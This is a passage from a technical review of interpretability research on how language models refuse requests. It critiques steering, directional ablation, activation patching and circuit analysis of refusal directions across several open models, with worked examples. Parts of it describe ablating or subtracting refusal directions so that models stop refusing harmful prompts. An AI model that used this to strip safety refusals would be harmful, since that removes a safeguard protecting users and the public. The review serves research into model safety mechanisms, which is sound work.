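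Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, so their vectors may partly reflect differences in style. Itai and colleagues instead built matched pairs, in which both prompts might begin "Write a tutorial on how to" and differ only in the task. Directions from matched pairs had consistently larger effects on abstention than directions of equal length from separate datasets, as one would expect if part of the unmatched vector represents irrelevant differences. However, the test prompts were also matched pairs, which may have favoured the directions computed from such pairs.

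Random controls are weaker still for ablation. Removing a random direction counts as a matched intervention because it also removes one dimension, but it removes much less of the activation. In Kazei's figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a typical activation has a length of about 1,640, and its cosine similarity with the probe's direction averages 0.36 on questions that the model declines. Ablating that direction would remove a component of about 0.36 × 1,640 = 590. The typical component along a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is 1,640/√2,048, or about 36. The random ablation would thus remove about one sixteenth as much and would probably leave refusals unchanged even if only the size of the removed component mattered. A fairer control would remove a direction along which activations are also large. The principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most, are suitable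 candidates and are on Barez and colleagues' list of baselines.

### Strong steering takes the model off-distribution

Deleting words from a prompt can leave a broken sentence that the model would rarely meet, and strong steering can do the same to its activations. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Before a layer of a transformer reads an activation, the model rescales it to a standard size, so a long added vector crowds out everything else. If the added vector is $a$ times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, what the layer reads contains the original activation multiplied by

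$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

At $a = 0.3$ the factor is 0.96, so what the model had computed about the prompt stays close to its usual size. The factor falls to 0.74 at $a = 0.9$ and to 0.12 at $a = 8$, where the model is responding mostly to the added vector rather than the prompt.

In Kazei's tests on 12 questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, a push about eight times as long as the activation raised the share of replies judged to be refusals from 0% to 75%. An equally long push in the opposite direction, which should have made refusals rarer, raised them to 83%, so the first increase is not strong evidence for the direction. Kazei attributes both increases to the size of the push. In Gemma-2-2B, a push about six times as long as the activation produced refusals on 87% of wrongly answered questions, and longer pushes produced fewer (67%, then 57%). A push of six times the length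 in the opposite direction also produced refusals on 40% of the questions, and some of those replies began with stray words in French or in Cyrillic script.

Kazei therefore repeated the Gemma experiment with weaker pushes and random controls. With a push about 0.3 times the activation's length, the real direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–7% for two random vectors. At about 0.9 times, the real direction turned 40% into refusals and the random vectors up to 20%. As in the experiment on harmful replies, the stronger push had a larger effect, but the effect was less clearly different from that of the controls.

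Experimenters can catch such problems by reporting a dose curve, which shows the effect of adding and subtracting the direction at many strengths. If the direction controls refusal, small changes should have some effect, larger ones should have more, and adding and subtracting should have opposite effects. An effect that appears only at extreme strength, or is the same whether the direction is added or subtracted, probably comes from damage to the model. The curve is harder to interpret when the refusal rate starts near 0% or 100%. In the study by Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B already refused every harmful test request, so adding the direction could not raise the refusal rate, and only subtracting it was informative.

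Comparing strengths across models also requires a common unit, because activation lengths differ between models. At the points where Kazei intervened, a typical activation had a length of 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma-2-2B and 39 in Llama-3.2-3B. An added vector of length 300 would be 0.18 times as long as the activation in Qwen, 0.92 times in Gemma and 7.7 times in Llama. For this reason, Kazei expresses strength relative to the activation's length, as do Scherbakov and colleagues.

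Even that doesn't make interventions equally disruptive. Scherbakov and colleagues steered ordinary replies at strength 0.5 and counted a reply as degenerate if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Steering towards the named concepts made 16.6% of replies degenerate in Qwen and 0.6% in Gemma. Reversing the sign of the vector, to steer towards the opposite concepts, raised these rates to 47.0% and 1.9%. Itai and colleagues found that more than 10% of replies collapsed at the highest strength they used, for example into repeated words, and that steering in the early layers often had the same result.

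A broken reply, such as a string of repeated words, is scored as a loss of refusal by a phrase list, but a harm grader may score it as an improvement in safety. Experimenters should therefore count broken replies separately, and compare the real and random vectors at strengths where the model still writes coherent text with either one.

Ablation has no adjustable strength, but it can also take the model off-distribution. It always sets the component along the direction to zero, which may not be a normal value. In the two-dimensional example, zero is one standard deviation below the harmless average, so many harmless prompts have values close to it. If harmless prompts instead averaged 5 along the direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, zero would be ten standard deviations below the average. A change in refusals might then result from an activation unlike any the model normally produces,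 rather than from the absence of a refusal signal. Reporting where zero falls relative to the normal range would show which case applies.

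## Whether steering works through the model's own route to refusal

Adding a vector can make a model refuse through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate, as in the first section's toy model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a mechanism a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on normal inputs but becomes active during an intervention and affects the output. The resulting refusal looks just like an ordinary one. Even if the vector produces refusals more effectively than a random one, it may still work through a hidden pathway, because a random vector is unlikely to activate that particular pathway.

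### Patching an activation, or one direction in it

Activation patching is the main tool for tracing a model's own route, and the recovery score in the previous section also uses it. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt but replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a component's activation from the first prompt makes the model complete the second with "Paris", that component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

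An experimenter can also patch only the part of an activation that lies along a direction. If $v$ is a unit vector, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on the two prompts, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

This looks safer than steering, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that it can still activate a hidden pathway.

### How a direction can borrow its effect

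A patch along $v$ can work only if the activation's component along $v$ differs between the two prompts and changing that component can affect the output. But $v$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions. It can be the sum of a causally disconnected direction, whose value differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the model, and a dormant direction, whose value is almost the same on both prompts but would affect later parts if it changed. Patching along $v$ then moves the activation along the dormant direction because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

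Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is always $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from the input 5, with activation $(5, 0, 5)$, into the input 1, with activation $(1, 0, 1)$.

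| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the readings along the combined direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which is added to the activation. The second coordinate, which the network itself always sets to zero, is now 2 and contributes 4 to the output. The combined direction is as good an explanation as the third coordinate if we judge by the output alone.

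They then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced how attention heads in GPT-2 pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for an MLP layer between them. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction inside that MLP layer and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

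| What they patched | Inside the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a component that has no effect on its own is removed, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. DAS inside an MLP layer therefore fails the kind of randomisation test that some saliency maps failed.

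Patching the residual stream worked better, and they recommend looking there. Every component that writes to a token adds to the same stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token. Researchers usually compute refusal directions there, which is mildly reassuring.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They tested the tiny network's third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal, by removing its disconnected part. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part that affects the output. Patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives and the test rejects a direction it should accept.

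This figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. But the combined direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and the relevant part of both directions is the same after rescaling. Without rescaling, the combined direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third coordinate does. Either way, the test can't identify the faithful direction in the tiny network. The test has more information in a real MLP layer, which has hundreds of outputs.

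Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment with names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

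The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. If patching a whole layer has no effect, the layer may be uninvolved, or it may contain two signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out cancellation, and that rotating the tiny network's coordinates turns the combined direction into the faithful one. They find cancellation implausible because, they argue, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a combined direction. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of cancellation as a discovery about the model's causal structure. But if two signals cancel on ordinary prompts, neither alone explains the model's reply to those prompts.

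### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this into a measurement. They patch the whole activation at the same place and use its effect as the reference, because copying everything involves no training and transfers only what the model computed there. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole:

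$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations, $w$ is the gradient of the output, and the $d_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. In the tiny network, the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third coordinate contributes +4. These add up to 4, the actual change in the output. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together move the output in the opposite direction.

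This is common. In six small language models, DAS directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places in the residual stream. At 4,300 places, a trained direction changed the output even though the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The residual stream is evidently less safe than Makelov and colleagues' results suggested. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace the excess mainly to the training objective, which usually rewards an ever larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

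Refusal directions should suffer less from this problem because they are computed as a difference in means, not trained to produce an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, patching along the difference in means has the same effect as patching the whole activation if all pairs of prompts differ along a single direction and the type of prompt determines the answer. In their measurements on all but one task, patching along the difference in means had 88% of the effect of patching the whole activation. However, refusal studies often choose the most effective of a hundred or more candidate vectors, which also favors large effects, though less strongly than training does. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only base models and only patching, and they warn that their numbers don't carry over to steering or ablation.

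In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether an intervention can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they did not change the models' normal behaviour. On a task about gender, 81–100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. A check for units outside their normal range could usually identify these cases (it scored 0.82–1.00, where 0.5 is guessing). Researchers could apply this check to a steered refusal without knowing the right mechanism in advance, although Liu's result covers only pathways that show up in individual units.

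### Attribution patching is a saliency method

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a model can have more than 100,000 connections between components. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with attribution patching. If $m$ is the output of interest, such as the score of a refusal token minus the score of a compliance token, the estimated effect of patching $h_A$ into the run on prompt B is

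$$(h_A - h_B) \cdot \nabla m(h_B)$$

Attribution patching uses one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of patching each component in the model. It uses the same formula as gradient times input, with a component's activation in place of an input word and the other prompt's activation as the baseline. This makes it a saliency method applied inside the model, with the same weaknesses as other saliency methods.

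Saturation can make attribution patching inaccurate. Suppose a component produces a signal $s$ of 6 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, and the refusal score is $\min(1, s/2)$. Patching the harmful value into the harmless run raises the score by 1, and the opposite patch lowers it by 1. But the gradient is ½ at 0 and zero at 6, so attribution patching estimates a rise of 3 and no fall. Averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values, as integrated gradients would, gives estimates of a 0.9 rise and a 1.2 fall.

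Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the approximation at the last state before the output, where they knew the true effect exactly. With gradients taken halfway between the two activations, the typical error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. Attribution patching takes the gradient at the starting point, which gave errors about twice as large and in the opposite direction. Estimates for earlier layers may be less accurate because more computation follows those layers. A study that uses attribution patching should compare a sample of its estimates with real patches, and rerun the method on a randomised model, as it would for a saliency map over a prompt.

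### The circuit behind refusal steering

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used the version with averaged gradients to find out how a refusal vector takes effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The study compared two runs on the same prompt, one with the vector and one without, rather than runs on two different prompts. It kept only prompts for which steering had changed whether the model refused. At each position in the reply where the two runs favoured different tokens, it estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

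They then built circuits from the highest-scoring connections and tested them with real interventions. They steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. If $m(C)$ is the resulting preference for the steered reply, $m(\varnothing)$ the preference without steering, and $m(M)$ the preference with the whole model steered, the share of the steering effect that the circuit recovers is

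$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The table shows how many connections it took to recover 85% of the effect.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Connections from the steering layer onward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves, and random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. Gradient errors could have made the circuits larger than necessary, but they can't have produced the 85% recovery, because this test runs the model instead of estimating effects from gradients.

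The random circuits are a weak control, though. If a signal has to cross three connections in a row, a random 20% of connections will contain all three only 0.8% of the time. Almost any circuit that connects the steering layer to the output would do better than a random one.

Cheng and colleagues also compared three refusal vectors in Gemma and Llama: the difference in means, a vector trained to predict refusing or complying replies, and a vector trained to prefer one kind of reply over the other. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42, yet when two of their circuits were compared, about 90% of the connections in the smaller one were also in the larger one. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the model's connections, would overlap by about 10%. The circuit for one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others. This is good evidence that quite different vectors can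 act through the same later components.

The study tested only refusal, so it doesn't show whether those components are specific to refusal. They may form a general path from the steering layer to the output, through which a vector for formality or pessimism would also act. Repeating the study with an unrelated vector would help. If the circuit for formality overlapped 90% with the one for refusal, we would learn little about refusal from its circuit.

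An attention head computes scores that determine which tokens it attends to, and values that determine what it copies from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered values, steering lost 8.83% of its performance on average, compared with 64% when they froze the values. Steering therefore mostly changes what the heads copy rather than which tokens they attend to.

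The small role of attention scores in steering agrees with one sign of ordinary processing in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. Whole-activation patches kept 90% of their effect when attention scores were frozen, whereas DAS directions lost 75% of theirs at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. But Cheng and colleagues added the steering vector at every token, so a head would pick it up whichever tokens it attended to. In an ordinary refusal, the signal may start at only a few tokens, and heads would have to attend to those. The small role of attention scores could therefore be a result of how steering is done rather than of how the model refuses.

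### Looking for the circuit in ordinary refusals

A circuit found by comparing steered and unsteered runs explains how steering works, but using it to explain ordinary refusals requires evidence from the model without steering.

One experiment would apply the same method to harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones, without a steering vector, and measure how much the resulting circuit overlaps with the steering circuit. That overlap should be compared with a baseline, such as the steering circuit's overlap with the circuit for the difference between formal and informal prompts. A more direct experiment would run the previous section's sufficiency and necessity tests on the steering circuit, using harmful prompts and no steering vector. If the model still refuses when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with their values from harmless prompts, the circuit is sufficient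 for ordinary refusal. If it still refuses when only the circuit's activations are replaced, the model has another route to refusal.

Cheng and colleagues do neither. Some of their comparisons pair an ordinary refusal of a harmful prompt with a run on the same prompt with the vector subtracted. But a connection that carries an ordinary refusal signal and doesn't respond to the vector has the same value in both runs, so it scores zero. The circuits also begin at the steering layer, so they leave out how the model recognised the request as harmful. They say plainly that they analyse the steered model.

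*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) provides part of the comparison by studying six models without steering. It swapped only the outputs of attention heads that detect harmful content between harmful and neutral prompts, then measured how much a later group, the refusal heads, wrote along the refusal direction. In five of the models, neutral values lowered the refusal heads' contribution and harmful values raised it. The swaps accounted for 19.5–34.6% of the gap between harmful and neutral prompts in one direction and 39.4–70.6% in the other. This is evidence of an ordinary route from detecting harm to writing the refusal signal, but a substantial part of the gap must have other sources. The study also measured only the signal, not whether the models refused.

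*Beyond Shallow Alignment* patches the whole residual stream at one layer from a harmless prompt into a harmful one and measures the change in the model's preference for a refusal token. This avoids the risk of selecting a misleading direction, but it can't identify which direction matters. Neither study measures the overlap with a steering circuit. Tanyel and Ayvaz list as open the closely related question of whether an edit trained to remove a behaviour can suppress it by a different route and leave the model's own route intact.

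### Where the refusal signal comes from

Cheng and colleagues followed the signal from the steering layer onward. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examines the components before that layer in four open-weight models, including Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers applied directional ablation to the outputs of individual attention and MLP components instead of the whole residual stream, and searched for a small set of components that would reproduce the effect of ablating the whole stream. Sets with 28–48% of the components reproduced 88–101% of the effect on refusals. Ablating only the remaining components had some effect in Qwen and Mistral but almost none in the other two models, so the signal is more redundant in Qwen and Mistral.

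Siu and colleagues also measured what each component does on ordinary prompts. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, one can divide the refusal direction $r$ among them. If $r_c$ is the difference between component $c$'s mean output on harmful and on harmless prompts, its share is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The selected sets accounted for 50–63% of the direction, and components that the search had discarded as unnecessary accounted for the rest. A set that reproduces nearly all of an intervention's effect may therefore produce little more than half of the signal on ordinary prompts, so reproducing the effect isn't enough to show that the set is responsible for the ordinary signal. The two findings are compatible because removing half of the signal may be enough to take it below the level at which the model refuses.

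The largest individual shares came from attention components. MLP shares were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen had negative shares, meaning they wrote less along the refusal direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Dropping these two from the set still weakened the intervention. This is possible because ablation removes everything a component writes along the direction, while $\alpha_c$ measures only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

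*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, looks further back for concepts that might trigger the signal. It computes the gradient of the activation's projection onto the refusal direction with respect to an earlier layer, then looks for SAE latents whose directions match that gradient. For a request to "develop a strategy for hugging a person", the best match was a latent for sexual content. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the best matches included latents for scams and danger.

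Without steering, the model answered both prompts normally. Adding the sexual-content latent made it refuse to write explicit material, and adding the scam latent made it refuse to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen latents had less effect on the refusal reading. The match between each latent and the model's stated reason suggests that the added concept changed how the model interpreted the request, and that this led to the refusal.

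Still, the gradient shows which latents would push the model towards refusing, not which were active on the prompt. Attribution patching would multiply the gradient by a difference in activation. This method doesn't, so it could select a latent that was inactive throughout, and adding that latent would create a new cause for refusal instead of revealing an existing one. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) likewise reports features that can cause refusal although they were not active at first. The three test prompts were also written by hand to lie near the border between answering and refusing.

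To explain real refusals, researchers would have to start from prompts that the model refuses. The study suggests that the gradient may be less informative on these prompts because the refusal signal is already saturated. Patching the latents directly would avoid that problem. Researchers could take a harmless question that the model refuses, replace the active latents one at a time with their values from a reworded version that it answers, and see which replacement ends the refusal.

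## Whether the direction stands for refusal and nothing else

A direction can change refusals through the model's own route and still have the wrong label. Saliency maps have a similar problem. An image classifier scores every class, and each score can have its own map, but some methods produce nearly the same map for every class. In an example Cynthia Rudin published in 2019, a photograph's map for "Siberian husky" looked much like its map for "transverse flute". This can also happen with the six-pixel strip in the section on randomisation. Gradient times input can highlight only the two bright pixels, so the maps for any two classes mark the same pixels and differ only in the sizes and signs of the scores. Such a map may show where the dog is without explaining why the classifier chose "husky".

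The equivalent check for a refusal vector is to compare it with vectors for other concepts, such as "I don't understand the question". This is the stricter control described in the section on adding and removing directions.

### What else separates harmful prompts from harmless ones

Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. *HARC* (2026) uses 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. AdvBench consists mostly of one-sentence commands, while messages in UltraChat can be questions or include long passages of text. Prompts from AdvBench and UltraChat therefore differ in wording and length as well as in harmfulness.

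Suppose the activations have three perpendicular directions, one each for harm, being a command and being short. If the harmful set differs from the harmless set by 3 units of harm, 2 of command and 1 of shortness, the difference vector is (3, 2, 1). Its cosine similarity with the harm direction is 3/√14, or 0.80, and 36% of its squared length comes from command and shortness. Collecting more prompts from the same datasets doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. A better remedy is to match the prompts in pairs, as Itai and colleagues did. One can also build a vector from harmless commands and harmless questions and test whether it changes refusals too.

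Joad and colleagues checked one of these confounds, topic, while comparing vectors for eleven kinds of refusal. They had a language model label the subject of every prompt that called for a refusal, then grouped the labels into 18 domains. No domain accounted for more than 12% of the prompts, and each kind of refusal drew on many domains. Politics and law appeared in all eleven kinds, and technology and health in ten. Topic alone therefore can't explain why the vectors differ. But a vector also depends on the harmless prompts that the researcher subtracts, and this check didn't compare their topics with those of the refusal prompts. It also didn't cover wording or length.

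### Harmfulness or refusal

Even perfectly matched pairs don't separate harm from refusal, because a model usually refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the special markers that chat models expect at the end of a user's message. They sorted instructions into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then asked whether the instructions the model had mishandled more closely resembled the harmful ones it had refused or the harmless ones it had answered.

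At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful instructions it had answered resembled those for harmful instructions it had refused. At the last token of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless instructions it had answered. Harmless instructions it had refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the earlier token therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later token whether the model will refuse. If so, a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

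The researchers then built a harmfulness vector from the earlier token and compared it with the usual refusal vector from the later one. Adding either vector made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. So the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness vector to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No".

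The result for the harmfulness vector is convincing, because a vector that merely promoted refusals would not make the model say "Certainly". The result for the refusal vector is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and a natural way to begin a refusal. The vector may have left the model's judgement unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or changed it while also promoting "No". According to a reply in the comments on the LessWrong post about the study, when the question doesn't require "Certainly" or "No", the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still says something like "No". A fairer test would use neutral answers, such as A and B, and swap their meanings in half of the trials.

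Reading from a different token also doesn't remove the differences between datasets. *HARC* computes both of its vectors from the same 600 prompts, so differences in wording or length can affect either vector.

Joad and colleagues made a different comparison, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, that holds harm fixed. They computed the usual vector (refused harmful prompts minus answered harmless ones) and a second vector from harmless prompts only (refused minus answered). If activations were simply the sum of a harm signal and an equally strong refusal signal at right angles to it, the first vector would contain both signals, the second would contain only refusal, and their cosine similarity would be 0.71. The measured value was about 0.10. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, since separate estimates of the harmless-only vector had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with each other. A vector from harmful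 prompts only (refused minus answered) should also isolate refusal, but its cosine similarity with the harmless-only vector was just 0.28.

This may be compatible with the finding that activations at the end of the prompt, where Joad and colleagues also read them, are grouped by behaviour, although the two seem to conflict. A refused harmless prompt can be closer to the refused group than to the answered group even if most of what distinguishes it lies in other directions. The models also differed, and refused harmless prompts probably differ from answered ones in wording and topic. The cosine between the usual vector and the harmless-only one was higher, at 0.39, in a comparison with XSTest prompts. Still, a vector built from harmful and harmless prompts apparently captures only part of what happens when a model refuses a harmless prompt.

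### Eleven vectors with much the same effect

Joad and colleagues' main experiment covers eleven kinds of refusal. They include refusals to help with crimes or write hate speech, and replies to requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The vectors for these kinds pointed in quite different directions. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.92 between the vectors for crime and hate speech, and −0.06 between those for over-refusal and incomplete requests. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6.

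It is tempting to treat those middling values as a sign of a partly shared refusal signal, but the design could produce them without one. Ten of the eleven vectors subtract the mean of harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose that two refusal categories and the harmless pool have means $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are equally long and at right angles to one another. Then

$$\cos(a-c,\; b-c) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{2\lVert c \rVert^2} = 0.5$$

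The shared $-c$ term alone would give the two vectors a cosine of 0.5, so 0.5 is a better baseline here than zero. The actual values vary too much for the shared term to explain them fully.

The researchers then added each vector while the model answered 200 harmful and harmless test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At the main steering strength, all eleven vectors made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B gave similar results for most vectors, but the vector for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in both. Joad and colleagues describe the vectors as a shared one-dimensional control knob.

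The vectors' near-identical effects are like a saliency map that looks the same for every class, and they are partly due to the choice of strength. Once a model refuses nearly everything, no vector can look much stronger than another. In a separate sweep on Gemma, at 60% of the highest strength, the vectors for incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests produced refusals on 47–71% of harmless prompts, compared with 96–100% for the seven others. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors have distinguishable curves, which converge to near-identical effects at high strength.

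Counting refusals also hides differences in the reasons the replies give. In another test on Gemma, a judge model sorted 25 steered refusals per vector by reason. All the refusals produced with the vectors for humanising and unsupported requests cited the model's limitations, while all those produced with the general safety vector cited safety or ethics. The match was looser in Llama, where the humanising vector most often produced safety refusals. These vectors thus carry some information about the reason for refusing.

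Joad and colleagues checked whether this information was just the topic of the prompts by rewriting prompts to keep their subject but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilding the vectors. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new vector raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 of 50 without steering to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no measurable effect. These small increases could be chance, but the unsteered model is a weak comparison because the original vectors for humanising and unsupported requests had produced no safety refusals in the sorting test. The rewriting therefore probably changed those vectors more than the increases suggest. Running the original and rebuilt vectors on the same prompts would show the effect of rewriting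 more clearly.

The researchers also looked for latents common to all eleven kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked 16,384 SAE latents using the comparison of refused and answered prompts described in the first section. In each of three layers, roughly 880 of the top 1,000 latents were the same for every kind, and the researchers interpret these as a shared core. This overlap needs a baseline too. A latent that is inactive on all the prompts scores zero, and if fewer than 1,000 latents score above zero, inactive ones could fill the rest of every list in the same order. Ranking the latents for eleven arbitrary groups of harmless prompts would show how much overlap the procedure produces by itself.

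Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than steering did. When the researchers ablated a single safety-derived direction in Gemma, the model still refused 34–45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests it had refused before, but only 0–15% of the prompts in the other categories. Many refusals unrelated to safety evidently depend on something other than this direction.

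### How one direction can suffice when many exist

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many. They used gradient descent to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region is a cone, which contains every combination of some perpendicular basis vectors $b_i$ with weights that are never negative:

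$$\Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}, \quad \text{excluding zero}$$

Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

The two findings are compatible, because many more directions may be able to change a decision than the model uses to make it. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score $w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$, so any vector with a positive component along $w$ pushes the model towards refusal. If $w$ is made up of equal parts of five perpendicular directions, each has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about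 0.45, with $w$. An experimenter could still find that adding any of the five raises the score, even though the model uses only $w$ to decide.

The same model accounts for the weaker directions in larger cones. Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation $10w$, which gives a score of 10. Ablating $w$ lowers the score to 0. Ablating one of $n$ equal parts lowers it to $10(1 - 1/n)$, which is 5 for two parts, 6.7 for three and 8 for five. The refusal disappears with two or three parts but not with five. Directions closer to the middle of the cone have a larger component along $w$, so ablating them lowers the score more. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise observed that the basis vectors, which lie at the cone's edges, tend to fail first.

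"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" shows that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. When one of two perpendicular refusal directions was ablated, the activations' similarity to the other also fell in later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, and the paper presents this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms.

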